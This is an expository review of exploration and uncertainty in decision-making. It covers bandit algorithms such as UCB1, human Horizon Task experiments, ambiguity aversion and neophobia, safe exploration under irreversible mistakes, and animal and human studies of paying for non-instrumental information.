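# Directed exploration, neophobia and ambiguity aversion in human and animal decision-making

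## The exploration problem and the words for uncertainty

Exploration is choosing an option that a learner knows little about over a familiar one, and exploitation is choosing whatever looks best on the evidence so far. Anyone who has to act while still learning must trade one off against the other. A diner who always goes back to the same restaurant never finds a better one nearby, but always trying somewhere new makes no use of past meals. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* (Tomov, Truong and colleagues, 2020) gives this example and a weightier one, whether to marry one's present partner or keep looking. Psychologists study the trade-off in people, ecologists in foraging animals and computer scientists in learning programs. Nobody can compute the perfect balance outside the simplest cases, so people, animals and programs all rely on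 rules of thumb.

### The multi-armed bandit

The simplest formal version of the exploration problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines, or "arms", each of which pays out at random around its own fixed, unknown average. Each play yields one payout from the chosen machine and no information about the others, and the gambler tries to collect as much as possible. Researchers have worked on the problem since a 1933 paper by William Thompson (Slivkins, 2019, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*). Much of its appeal comes from two simplifications: playing one machine does not change another, and the gambler can return to any machine at any time.

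A gambler can explore in two ways. Random exploration adds chance to the choice, so the gambler sometimes picks an option other than the apparent best, as when someone new to a neighbourhood picks restaurants haphazardly. Directed exploration means choosing an option because it is uncertain. A long-time resident might try a restaurant that opened last week because nobody has told her whether it is good, and may go several times until she is sure it is no better than her favourite. Tomov and colleagues describe directed exploration as equivalent to adding an uncertainty bonus to an option's estimated value, with a larger bonus for a more uncertain option. Random exploration can also depend on uncertainty. In Thompson sampling, the learner draws one guess at each option's value from its current beliefs and takes the option with the highest guess. When those beliefs are vaguer, the guesses vary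 more, and so do the choices.

The value of exploration depends on the horizon, the number of choices still to come in which the learner can use what it finds out now. Suppose arm A always pays 0.6, and arm B is equally likely to pay 0.9 every time or 0.1 every time. B's expected payout is 0.5, so a gambler with one play left should choose A. With six plays left, always choosing A earns 3.6. Trying B once, then staying with it if it pays 0.9 and switching to A if it pays 0.1, earns 4.25 on average. For the same reason, a holidaymaker might try a new restaurant on the first evening and return to the best one on the last. Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) built a laboratory game on this idea, the Horizon Task, in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*.

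### Optimism as a rule

In most bandits one play settles nothing, because payouts vary. A well-known family of algorithms handles this by giving each arm a score, its average payout so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the arm's plays accumulate, and always playing the arm with the highest score. The version that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, call UCB1, for "upper confidence bound", applies to payouts between 0 and 1. After one play of every arm, the score is

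average payout + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of plays so far on all arms together, n is the number on the arm in question, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a gambler has made 32 plays. Arm A has paid 0.6 on average over 30 of them, and arm B has paid 0.4 on average over the other 2. Twice the natural logarithm of 32 is about 6.93. For A, 6.93 divided by 30 is 0.23, and the square root of that gives a bonus of 0.48 and a score of 0.6 + 0.48 = 1.08. For B, 6.93 divided by 2 is 3.47, which gives a bonus of 1.86 and a score of 0.4 + 1.86 = 2.26. The rule picks B, although B has so far paid a third less per play. Only the order of the scores matters. They are not forecasts, since no arm here can pay more than 1. If B goes on averaging 0.4, its bonus falls with every play, while A's rises slowly as the total number of plays, t, grows. After 14 more plays of B, A's score is about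 1.11 and B's is about 1.09, so the rule returns to A.

The size of the bonus comes from the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, a standard limit on how far an average is likely to stray from the truth. For n independent payouts between 0 and 1, the chance that their average falls short of the arm's true mean by a or more is at most e^(−2na²). Substituting the bonus for a gives t^(−4), which is about one in a million at 32 plays, so the arm's true mean almost certainly does not exceed its score. The principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty is to act as if every option were as good as the evidence allows. If an arm has a high score because it has paid well, playing it brings in money. If the score is high because the gambler has barely tried the arm, playing it provides the evidence that will correct the score. By contrast, a pessimistic gambler who underrates B and stops playing it never gets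 the payouts that would show the mistake.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the bonus an "exploration bonus" and writes it with a slightly different logarithm. It credits the method to the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins, who published it in 1985.

Theorists judge such rules by regret, the amount a learner can expect to lose by not always playing the best arm. Lai and Robbins proved that, under mild assumptions, regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of plays. Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1's regret also grows only logarithmically, with a bound that holds after any number of plays. For two arms whose true means differ by 0.2, this bound is about 369 after 10,000 plays and 553 after a million. Always playing the worse arm would give a regret of 2,000 and 200,000.

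Random exploration can also do well by this measure. If the gambler devotes a fixed share of plays to arms picked at random, regret grows in proportion to the number of plays, but if that share shrinks over time, regret can grow only logarithmically. Auer and colleagues simulated several rules on seven bandit problems. A shrinking random share almost always performed best when tuned to the problem, but its performance worsened quickly when it was badly tuned. The mathematics therefore does not settle which kind of exploration a sensible creature ought to use, and only experiments can show which kinds people and animals use.

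### Risk, ambiguity and novelty

The word "uncertainty" covers at least two situations that people treat differently. Under risk, the chooser knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes, while under ambiguity the chooser does not. Economists often call ambiguity Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty* gives a roulette wheel as an example of risk, and a weather forecast for a distant holiday destination, based on thin or conflicting evidence, as an example of ambiguity. The same bet can be risky or ambiguous, depending on what the chooser knows. *Disentangling Risk and Uncertainty* describes a friend who offers 30 euros if a die lands on four or more. With a fair die, the bet is risky because the chance of winning is known to be one half, but if the friend brought the die and might have weighted it, the bet is ambiguous.

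Standard expected utility theory, the economists' account of rational choice, gives no reason to treat known and unknown odds differently. Under it, someone who does not know the odds should form a best estimate and act on it. Yet many people prefer known odds to unknown ones when the two are otherwise equivalent. This preference is called ambiguity aversion, and Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment with urns of coloured balls made it famous. According to the systematic review *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, attitudes to risk and to ambiguity are not interchangeable, so someone who readily gambles at known odds may still avoid unknown ones.

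Sampling also separates risk from ambiguity. Six hundred rolls of the suspect die would remove most of the ambiguity but none of the risk, because the outcome of the next roll would still be uncertain. The UCB1 bonus depends only on play counts, so an arm that always pays 0.5 and an arm that pays 0 or 1 at random get the same bonus after the same number of plays. The rule's optimism is therefore about ambiguity, and it makes sense only where sampling is possible. Ellsberg's chooser bets once, so they can't use what they would learn from the bet.

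Biologists mostly use a different pair of terms. Neophobia is avoiding something, or being slow to approach it, because it is new, and *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* lists reports of it in insects, reptiles, fish and humans. Neophilia is attraction to something because it is new. The two are independent motives, according to *Neophilia in wolves and dogs*. The same toddler may refuse to touch an unfamiliar vegetable but be unable to leave an unfamiliar telephone alone. To measure neophobia, experimenters usually compare how long an animal takes to start eating with and without a strange object nearby. To measure neophilia, they usually put out the object without food and record how soon the animal approaches it or how long it handles it, as *Seizing opportunities*, on Goffin's cockatoos, describes. Neophobia is an advantage where predators or other dangers are common, and neophilia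 where the environment is varied and changeable.

Novelty and uncertainty overlap but are not the same. Someone may pass a neighbour's dog every day for years without learning its temper, so the dog is familiar but uncertain. The usual brand of coffee in a redesigned packet looks new, though the buyer knows how it will taste. The difference matters when researchers try to identify what drives a choice. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* compared how well four learning algorithms predicted people's exploration of an unfamiliar environment. The novelty-seeking algorithm was the most probable account of most participants' behaviour, ahead of the information-seeking one. An animal or person that chooses the unknown option may be choosing whatever it has seen least, without estimating uncertainty.

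### Mistakes that no later choice can repair

A gambler who plays a poor arm loses a little and can go back to the good one on the next play. The regret guarantees depend on that freedom. When choices also change the chooser's situation, computer scientists use a Markov decision process, in effect a bandit in which every action also moves the learner from one state to another. To carry the guarantees over, they usually assume that the process is ergodic, meaning that some course of action leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe this informally as a world in which "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They complain that researchers present the assumption as a harmless technicality although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. A robot helicopter cannot recover on its own after a crash, and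 a careful skier avoids a slope into a valley that has no lift out. A bonus for rarely visited states makes the problem worse, because it rewards the learner for reaching states it has never visited, including a crash.

A better algorithm cannot remove the need for an assumption of this kind. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show why in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". A learner has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner has no information about which is which. For any policy, there is a version of the world in which the learner's regret grows in proportion to time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contains the same result. Neither optimism nor caution helps here, because taking an untried action may lead to Hell and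 avoiding it may mean missing Heaven.

Theorists therefore assume the difficulty away. Some periodically reset the learner to its starting point, and some assume that a way back always exists. Others score the learner only against the best it could do from its current position. Plaut and colleagues point out that, by this definition, a learner that has entered Hell counts as a success, since every action there is equally good.

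Moldovan and Abbeel relax the all-or-nothing assumption. They require that the learner, if recalled at any moment, could get home with at least a chosen probability. Requiring certainty would forbid almost everything, because some unlucky sequence of events can always break the machine. Their example of sensible exploration is a novice pilot with a model helicopter, who explores by lifting it barely off the ground, setting it down, and for a long while staying low enough that it would land safely if the power were cut.

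A terminal loss is an outcome after which no further choice or gain is possible, most clearly death for an animal. In the six-play example, suppose the bad kind of B closes the casino for good after paying its 0.1, and everything else stays the same. Trying B now yields an expected 0.5 on the first play, followed by five plays at 0.9 half of the time and nothing the other half. The expected total is 2.75, against 3.6 for staying with A. A longer horizon made exploration more attractive when the gambler could always go back to A, but here it makes exploration less attractive because there are more future plays to lose.

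People seek out uncertain options in some experiments and avoid them in others, and sometimes the same people do both, although one might expect caution everywhere because every living learner can die. The review *Chasing Unknown Bandits* starts from the prediction that people who can learn from repeated choices should seek out uncertain options, and a variety of bandit experiments support this. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy (2026) had 194 participants turn over cards to learn which of two decks on each of four tables held more of a given colour. The participants mostly chose the table they knew less about. On about a fifth of trials, when they knew very little about both tables on offer, they chose the better-known one instead. Danger cannot explain this avoidance, because nothing in the game could hurt them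 and the cards paid nothing while they explored. The researchers attribute it to the mental effort of choosing between two poorly understood options.

The unknown attracts people and animals under some conditions and repels them under others. The danger of an irreparable mistake is only one possible reason for the difference. Others include the horizon, the chance to sample, the effort of deciding and novelty itself. Experiments and field studies are needed to determine which conditions produce which response. A further question is whether these mixed responses are relevant to machines that must explore a world where some mistakes are final. If people and animals can be drawn to the unknown and still survive, optimism may have a place in the design of a safe learner. This inference needs care, because natural selection shaped animals' fears through many deaths, and a program starts without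 those fears.

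## Choosing between two slot machines: evidence for an uncertainty bonus

In early bandit experiments, some researchers found that people favoured uncertain options and others found no such preference. Wilson and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to a confound between reward and information. People learn only about the machines they play, and they mostly play the ones that pay well, so they end up knowing more about the better machine.

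Suppose a gambler has played machine A eight times, averaging 60 points, and machine B twice, averaging 40. If she now plays B, she may be checking a machine she knows little about, or she may have made a poor choice. An observer cannot tell which, because B is less familiar and also has the lower average. Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017), in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, point out that some neuroscientists had defined exploration as choosing the more informative option and others as choosing the less valuable one. Both groups had linked exploration to the same region at the front of the brain, but the confound made it impossible to tell what the region was doing.

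### Four forced choices, then one or six free ones

The Horizon Task removes the confound at one point in each game. Participants play a long series of short games, each with a new pair of machines. *Differential Effects of Psychotic Illness on Directed and Random Exploration* describes a typical version, in which one machine averages 40 or 60 points and the other's average is 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30 points higher or lower. The averages stay fixed throughout a game, but individual payouts vary around them with a standard deviation of 8, so participants can learn little about a small difference from a single play.

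The experimenters dictate the first four plays. In equal-information games, the participant plays each machine twice. In unequal-information games, she plays one machine once and the other three times. She then chooses freely, either once or six times, and knows from the start how many free choices she will have. Because the experimenters decide which machine she plays only once, it is as likely to be the better machine as the worse one. After the first free choice, participants again play the better machine more often and so learn more about it, which confounds reward with information. Most analyses therefore use only the first free choice.

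Participants have a reason to explore only when more choices will follow, so researchers compare the first free choice in games that allow one with the first in games that allow six. They measure directed exploration as how much more often people pick the machine they have seen only once in the longer games. They measure random exploration as how much more often people pick the machine that has paid less so far, using equal-information games. Some people may like or dislike uncertainty for its own sake, but that should affect a single choice as much as the first of six, so comparing the two kinds of game helps separate it from exploration.

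A simple model turns these choices into numbers. Leaving out a term for any habit of favouring the left or right machine, the probability of choosing the lesser-known machine is

1 / (1 + e^(−(D + A)/σ))

where D is that machine's estimated average minus the other's, A is the information bonus and σ is the decision noise, all in points. Suppose the lesser-known machine looks 5 points worse, so D is −5, and the noise is 8. With no bonus, the participant picks it 35% of the time. A bonus of 8 raises that to 59%. Doubling the noise instead raises it only to 42%. Noise can bring a choice closer to a coin toss, but only a bonus can make the worse-looking machine the favourite.

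Wilson and colleagues found both kinds of exploration. With more choices ahead, people leaned further towards the lesser-known machine and also chose less predictably. Later experiments have repeated the result, including those in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration*. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* (Warren, Wilson and colleagues, 2017) added a horizon of 11 and tested 22 people. The information bonus again grew with the horizon. On their first free choice, participants picked the machine with the lower average 33% of the time at horizon 1, 39% at horizon 6 and 38% at horizon 11. By this rough measure, they did not explore more with 11 choices than with six.

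### Relative and total uncertainty

The Horizon Task distinguishes only whether the player knows one machine better than the other or knows both equally well. Samuel Gershman, a Harvard psychologist, designed a bandit task that separates relative uncertainty, the difference between how unsure the player is about each machine, from total uncertainty, how unsure she is about the two combined. An uncertainty bonus, as in the upper-confidence-bound rule, depends on relative uncertainty, while the random exploration in Thompson sampling depends on total uncertainty.

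Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras, in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, ran this bandit online with 116 people, who each played 30 games of ten free choices. Every machine was labelled S for safe or R for risky. A safe machine paid the same amount every time, while a risky one's payoffs varied around its average. One play therefore reveals a safe machine's value but leaves some doubt about a risky one's. If a player's initial belief about each machine has a standard deviation of 10 points, one play reduces it to almost zero for a safe machine and to about 3.7 for a risky one, given the payoff spreads in this experiment.

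| Pair of machines | Relative uncertainty (points) | Total uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and safe | 0 | 0 |
| Safe and risky | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Risky and risky | 0 | 5.3 |

(Total uncertainty here is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard deviations.)

If people add an uncertainty bonus, they should choose the risky machine over a safe one even when it looks slightly worse. If they randomise more when unsure, they should respond less sharply to differences in value between two risky machines than between two safe ones. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras found both effects. Changing which machine was risky shifted the point at which people were indifferent, with no reliable change in how sharply they responded to value. Replacing two safe machines with two risky ones made people respond less sharply, with no reliable shift in the indifference point. A model with both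 kinds of exploration also fitted the choices better than a model with value alone or one with value and a bonus.

Someone who enjoys variable payouts would also prefer the risky machine, though, and the experiment had no short horizon to compare with the long one. The evidence on randomness is harder to explain away. Adding the extra randomness improved the fit even though the model accounted for how well a player could have learned each machine's value, so poorer learning about risky machines is less likely to be why people looked less responsive to value.

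Tomov and colleagues scanned the brains of 31 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging. Activity in the right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, tracked relative uncertainty, and activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, further back and higher up, tracked total uncertainty. These correlations do not establish that either region produces exploration. Researchers have to interfere with the brain and see what changes to test that.

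### Magnetic stimulation and drugs

Zajkowski and colleagues used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head briefly alters activity in the cortex beneath it. They applied a pattern of pulses that dampens activity to the right frontopolar cortex, behind the forehead, in one session and to the top of the head, as a control, in another. Their paired tests have 24 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to 25 people.

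After frontopolar stimulation, participants with six free choices picked the lesser-known machine less often on their first free choice. Stimulation made no detectable difference when they had only one free choice. It also did not change how often people picked the lower-paying machine in equal-information games. In the fitted model, the information bonus at horizon 6 fell by about 4.8 points, and 99% of the model's plausible estimates showed some fall. In the worked example above, taking 4.8 points off a bonus of 8 would cut the chance of choosing the lesser-known machine from 59% to 44%.

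The evidence is somewhat weaker when directed exploration is defined strictly, as the change in the bonus between the two horizons. Stimulation reduced that change by about 3.1 points, and 94% of the estimates showed a reduction. The sample was small and the key behavioural test was only moderately strong (p = 0.036), so the experiment supports a role for the frontopolar cortex in directed exploration but does not establish how large that role is.

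Warren and colleagues tried to influence random exploration with atomoxetine, a treatment for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. The drug raises background levels of noradrenaline, a chemical messenger in the brain, and one theory holds that high background levels make choices noisier and so help people to explore. Each of the 22 participants took the drug in one session and a placebo in the other, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which.

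As the researchers expected, atomoxetine did not change the information bonus. It did change random exploration, but opposite to the direction they had predicted. In unequal-information games, estimated decision noise rose from 5.2 at horizon 1 to 9.8 at horizon 6 under placebo, but only from 6.2 to 7.6 under the drug. In equal-information games, the drug reduced noise at horizon 11 but not at horizon 6.

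In *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021) later gave some participants propranolol, which blocks one family of noradrenaline receptors. Those participants were less likely than the placebo group to choose an option they had reason to think was poor. Atomoxetine, which raises noradrenaline, had also reduced a form of random choice. The two results suggest that random exploration depends partly on noradrenaline, but they don't fit a simple rule in which more noradrenaline means more exploration. Dubois and colleagues add that atomoxetine's effects are hard to interpret because it acts on several messenger systems.

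### When every payout is a loss

Wilson and two co-workers then asked whether people explore differently when they stand to lose. They recruited 39 people in and around Princeton and analysed data from the 34 who performed better than chance. Each person played 160 games in which the machines added points and 160 in which every play took points away, so that the aim was to find the machine that took the fewest.

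The information bonus and decision noise were both higher when people had six free choices than when they had one, and the increases were about the same for gains and losses. But people favoured the lesser-known machine more when facing losses, whether they had one choice or six. Because this extra preference did not grow with the number of choices, the researchers interpreted it as a liking for uncertainty itself rather than as extra exploration.

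Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses, is one possible explanation. In this theory, each additional point won or lost matters less than the one before, so people avoid uncertain gains and seek uncertain losses. The effect should be strongest for small amounts, where the value of a point changes fastest. The researchers compared this with another explanation, in which people start each game with a prior expectation of what machines usually pay and revise it as they see payouts.

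An invented example illustrates the second explanation. Suppose someone expects machines to pay 30 points and gives this expectation the same weight as one play. If a machine has paid 60 once, she estimates its average at 45. If another has paid 60 on each of three plays, she estimates 52.5, so the lesser-known machine looks 7.5 points worse. Now suppose she expects to lose 30, and both machines have taken 60 each time. She estimates −45 for the machine she has seen once and −52.5 for the other, so the lesser-known machine looks 7.5 points better. If the wins and losses are 40 instead of 60, the gap shrinks to 2.5 points in both cases. Under this account, the preference for one machine over the other should be strongest when the amounts are far from what the person expected.

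The participants' choices followed that pattern. They leaned towards the uncertain machine more when losses centred on 60 than on 40, and less when gains centred on 60 than on 40. The difference was clear for losses but only marginal for gains taken alone (p = 0.07). The researchers concluded that people hold a pessimistic prior about gains and an optimistic one about losses.

Optimism can therefore affect people's choices through their starting expectations as well as through a bonus. Zajkowski and colleagues had the same difficulty with their model, in which raising the prior mean favours the lesser-known machine much as a bonus does. The horizon, or number of choices remaining, helps to distinguish the two, because high starting expectations, unlike a bonus for information, should favour an unfamiliar machine equally at every horizon.

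### Counting, novelty and the cost of thinking

The Horizon Task can't show whether people estimate uncertainty or only count plays. Both machines' payouts vary by the same amount, so the uncertain machine is always the one with fewer plays, and a participant who favours the less-played machine would behave exactly like one who computes how precise her estimates are. Counting also takes much less work than tracking uncertainty, and it is all that UCB1 needs to calculate its bonus. Gershman's bandit gives better evidence that people estimate uncertainty, because a participant who only counts has no reason to treat a safe machine differently from a risky one that she has played just as often.

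A rule that takes even less computation is to favour options one has never tried. Dubois and colleagues tested for it with 60 people, who tried to pick large apples from trees. In each round they chose among three trees, having already seen three apples, one apple or none from each. Some rounds allowed one pick and others six. People chose a tree with no apples on show more often when they had six picks, which fits a bonus for novelty. With six picks they also chose a clearly poor tree slightly more often, which fits sometimes ignoring everything they know. Dubois and colleagues concluded that people use these simple rules alongside the more demanding ones.

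*The Effect of Reward Magnitude on Different Types of Exploration* (Shimomura and Morita, 2024) used a bandit task, adapted from one by Jeffrey Cockburn and colleagues, that separates novelty from uncertainty. Pictures represent the machines, and some return in later rounds with new odds of winning, so a player can recognize a picture without knowing what it now pays. In the earlier experiment, Cockburn and colleagues found that novelty attracted people throughout a round, while the attraction to uncertainty weakened as the round neared its end and people came to avoid uncertain options. An uncertainty bonus that depends on how many choices remain can explain this change, but a fixed preference for novelty cannot. Novelty also had its own effect, so part of what looks like an uncertainty bonus in other experiments may be attraction to novelty.

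Mental effort is another reason to expect people to fall short of an ideal explorer. Shimomura and Morita also describe an experiment by Brown and colleagues in which people given more to remember did less directed exploration and more random exploration. Godara and Alemán (2024) offer a theoretical explanation in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*. They model a player who can imagine future choices and their results, with a small penalty for each step. A player who imagines nothing takes the option with the best record. A player discovers that a lesser-known option is worth trying only by thinking ahead to how she could use the result, so raising the penalty removes the reason to explore on purpose. The theory matches the general pattern in earlier experiments, and Godara and Alemán list further predictions to test.

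In Abir and colleagues' card game, avoiding the less familiar table was associated with faster decisions and did not impair people's learning, as one would expect if they were saving effort.

### Changing payouts and the prospect of loss

Most of these experiments keep each machine's average payout fixed, but outside the laboratory averages can change, as when a restaurant hires a new chef. In *Not all uncertainty is alike*, Piray (2026) separates volatility, which is how fast an option's true average drifts, from stochasticity, which is how much single payouts vary around that average, as when a good restaurant serves one bad meal. Both make a learner less sure of the average, and standard rules such as Thompson sampling respond to both with more exploration. Piray proves that an ideal learner would respond to them in opposite ways.

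The proof uses a thought experiment in which a gambler can keep playing one machine or take a fixed salary and never play again. The machine's value to her is the smallest salary that would make her stop playing. The exploration bonus is the amount by which that salary exceeds her estimate of the machine's average payout. This bonus is the value of being able to learn more before deciding. It never falls when the machine's average drifts faster, because she can learn more from each play, and it never rises when single payouts become noisier, because she learns less from each play.

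This implies that, before playing either machine in Gershman's bandit, a player should be at least as keen to try the safe one as the risky one, since a single play reveals everything about it. A bonus that depends only on how unsure she is would treat the two alike. To Piray's knowledge, nobody has tested in people whether volatility and noise push exploration in opposite directions. But Fan, Gershman and Phelps, in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, studied 985 people under uncertainty that came from volatility. They found the familiar pattern of directed exploration following relative uncertainty and random exploration following total uncertainty, though people prone to physical symptoms of anxiety did less directed exploration.

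A newer study complicates the finding that people explore equally for gains and losses. In *Rate and noise in human amygdala drive increased exploration in aversive learning*, published in *Nature*, Tamar Reitich-Stolero and colleagues recorded single neurons in people who were learning which options to choose, with gain and loss trials mixed together. They report that people explored more when trying to avoid losses, and that noisier activity in the amygdala, a deep brain region involved in emotion, contributed to the difference. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Weighs Risks*, which reprints the abstract, describes a built-in willingness to take chances when facing losses. The abstract supports a narrower claim about exploration in one learning task, and it does not separate choosing an option because it is uncertain from choosing more randomly.

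In *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration* (2026), participants explored more when a choice included options that had earlier brought punishment. The increase was larger in people who, on a separate measure, weighed losses more heavily than gains. These results are in some tension with the Princeton experiment, where decision noise did not reliably differ between gains and losses. The difference may be due to the Princeton design, in which participants faced gains and losses in separate blocks and could adapt to one at a time, but nobody has shown this.

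Players can't lose anything that matters in any of the slot-machine games. Each game uses new machines, so a bad choice loses only a few points. The Princeton participants earned $12 for turning up and a performance bonus of at most $3, or about a quarter of a cent for each of their 1,120 free choices. In *Pupil size response within direct and random exploration and exploitation behaviors*, a 2026 experiment with the same task, participants received $20 however they played.

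## Paying for information that cannot be used

In the slot-machine games, what a player learns about a machine helps her with later choices, so she might try the lesser-known machine to earn more later or simply because she wants to know. Experimenters can separate these motives by offering non-instrumental information, which cannot change any later choice or outcome. Someone who cares only about reward should be indifferent to this information when it is free and should never give up any reward to get it. Monkeys, pigeons and people often want it anyway, and some give up a good deal of food or money for it.

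### Monkeys that choose to know early

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, trained two rhesus macaques to choose between two coloured targets by looking at one. A few seconds later the monkey received either a big drink of water (about 1 ml) or a tiny one (0.04 ml), with equal probability whichever target it chose. After one colour, a symbol appeared whose shape showed which drink was coming, while after the other colour the shape meant nothing. Within a few days, one monkey was choosing the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other almost always.

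Early notice might have made the water more enjoyable, for example by giving the monkey time to prepare its mouth. So the researchers ran a second version in which another symbol always revealed the size of the drink 1.5 seconds before it came, leaving the monkeys to choose between knowing sooner and knowing a little later. They still chose to know sooner, and when the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choices to match.

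The researchers also recorded 47 presumed dopamine neurons in the midbrain. These cells signal reward prediction errors, firing in bursts when an outcome is better than the animal expected and pausing when it is worse. They also became more active when the informative target appeared alone and less active when the uninformative one did, although both predicted the same amount of water. The difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference. The researchers analysed only cells that already signalled the value of water, so the result concerns reward neurons that also respond to the prospect of information, and it does not show that those neurons cause the preference.

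Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka suggest that the preference for advance information helps animals learn. An animal that learns from predictions as well as rewards needs predictive cues, and a liking for such cues would lead it to places where it can learn. They point out that the standard learning models of the time depended on advance information but gave it no value.

### What pigeons give up

The monkeys lost no water by choosing to know. Psychologists at the University of Kentucky gave eight hungry pigeons a similar choice, but the pigeons got less food if they chose to know. On each trial, a pigeon pecked one of two keys, which then showed a colour for ten seconds before the trial ended with or without food.

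| Option | Colour on the key | Food after that colour | Food overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces the result | A on 20% of trials, B on 80% | Always after A, never after B | 20% |
| Does not announce it | C on 20% of trials, D on 80% | Half the time after either | 50% |

By the twelfth session, the pigeons picked the option that gave food 20% of the time on 96.9% of their free choices. A bird that always took the better option would have earned food about 10 times in a session's 20 free choices. At the rate they actually chose, the pigeons could expect food about 4.2 times, or 58% less often. When the experimenters then changed the colours so that food followed both A and B on 20% of trials, the birds chose the option with those colours only 12.2% of the time. They could evidently tell which option gave more food, but had preferred the one whose colours signalled whether food was coming.

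The later study *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons* compared pigeons' earnings with and without such signals. On free choices over the last five sessions, they earned an average of 51.2 units of food with signals and 91.5 without. Adult humans seem less vulnerable. According to *Human Choice Predicted by Obtained Reinforcers, Not by Reinforcement Predictors*, their choices in this kind of task follow the rewards they have received more than the signals that predict them.

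### People who pay to know, or not to know

People do pay for information they cannot use in other tasks, though they usually give up less than the pigeons. Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, gave 40 people a series of lotteries with an even chance of winning 20 cents or nothing. While waiting for each result, participants watched five cards turn over one at a time. They could choose a set in which mostly black cards meant a win and mostly red cards a loss, or a set whose colours were unrelated to the result. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, deducted only if they won. At 5 cents, choosing it lowered their expected winnings from 10 cents to 7.5.

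Across all four prices, participants chose the informative cards on 44% of trials and gave up an average of 2.9% of the available winnings. They clearly preferred those cards when they were free and chose them less often as the price rose. Bennett and colleagues also report that participants chose them at a rate significantly above zero at each positive price, but this is weak evidence because a few careless key presses would produce the same result. Their model comparison is more persuasive. For 37 of the 40 participants, a model with a penalty for time spent uncertain predicted choices better than one based only on money. It also did better overall when the researchers left out the free trials.

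Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, gave 565 people and four monkeys closely matched tasks. Each offer showed four possible payouts, and its colour or texture indicated whether the chooser would learn the result in advance. People chose the informative offer 69% of the time and were willing to pay about 1 cent for the information, or 17% of an average offer's expected reward. One monkey gave up juice worth 16% of an average offer's expected reward.

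People would pay 1.06 cents for news about an uncertain payout, and 0.72 cents even when the payout was certain and the news gave them no new information. The researchers suggest that some people wanted confirmation that the money would reach their accounts. On that reading, the difference of about a third of a cent is a better estimate of what people would pay to resolve uncertainty. The monkeys also gave up more reward for information when the payout was uncertain, and they valued information more the earlier it came.

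The same researchers recorded from the lateral habenula, a small, deep brain structure that influences dopamine neurons. Many cells there combined the values of juice and information into a single signal. Weak electrical stimulation of the region changed the monkeys' choices as if it had subtracted value from the offer. This is stronger evidence than the 2009 recordings because the researchers intervened in the brain instead of only observing it.

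People also pay to avoid information. Psychologists at University College London, including Tali Sharot, offered people lotteries that could win or lose them money. Participants could choose whether to see a result, which counted towards their payment either way. They were keener to see the result when they could win money than when they could lose it. Neuroscience News' *How Your Brain Decides Between Knowledge and Ignorance* reports that people would pay both to learn of a good event in advance and to remain ignorant of a bad one. The brain's dopamine-rich reward circuit responded to the chance of learning about good outcomes but not bad ones, while the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, responded to both.

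In *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking*, people who took a placebo wanted information about possible gains more than about possible losses. People who took L-DOPA, which raises dopamine levels, showed no such difference. The drug changed their interest in information about losses but not about gains, which does not fit the idea that more dopamine makes people more curious about everything.

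### Uncertainty, good-news signals and anticipation

One explanation is that animals and people dislike uncertainty and so value whatever ends it. This fits Bennett and colleagues' model and the 2024 finding that information is worth more when it resolves more uncertainty and comes earlier. The uncertainty that mattered in the 2024 study was the spread of the payouts. People and monkeys valued news about an even chance of a big or small reward more than news about a gamble that could also give a middling reward, its most likely result. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory, is higher for the second gamble because it depends only on the probabilities.

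The pigeons' choices are a serious problem for this explanation. In an earlier experiment, pigeons could choose whether to have the result announced, and both options gave food equally often. They chose the announcement 98% of the time when food came on 12.5% of trials, but only 68% of the time when it came on 87.5%, although the uncertainty is the same in both cases. Some pigeons even prefer an announced 50% chance of food to certain food, which leaves no uncertainty to resolve. A dislike of uncertainty also cannot explain why people pay to remain ignorant.

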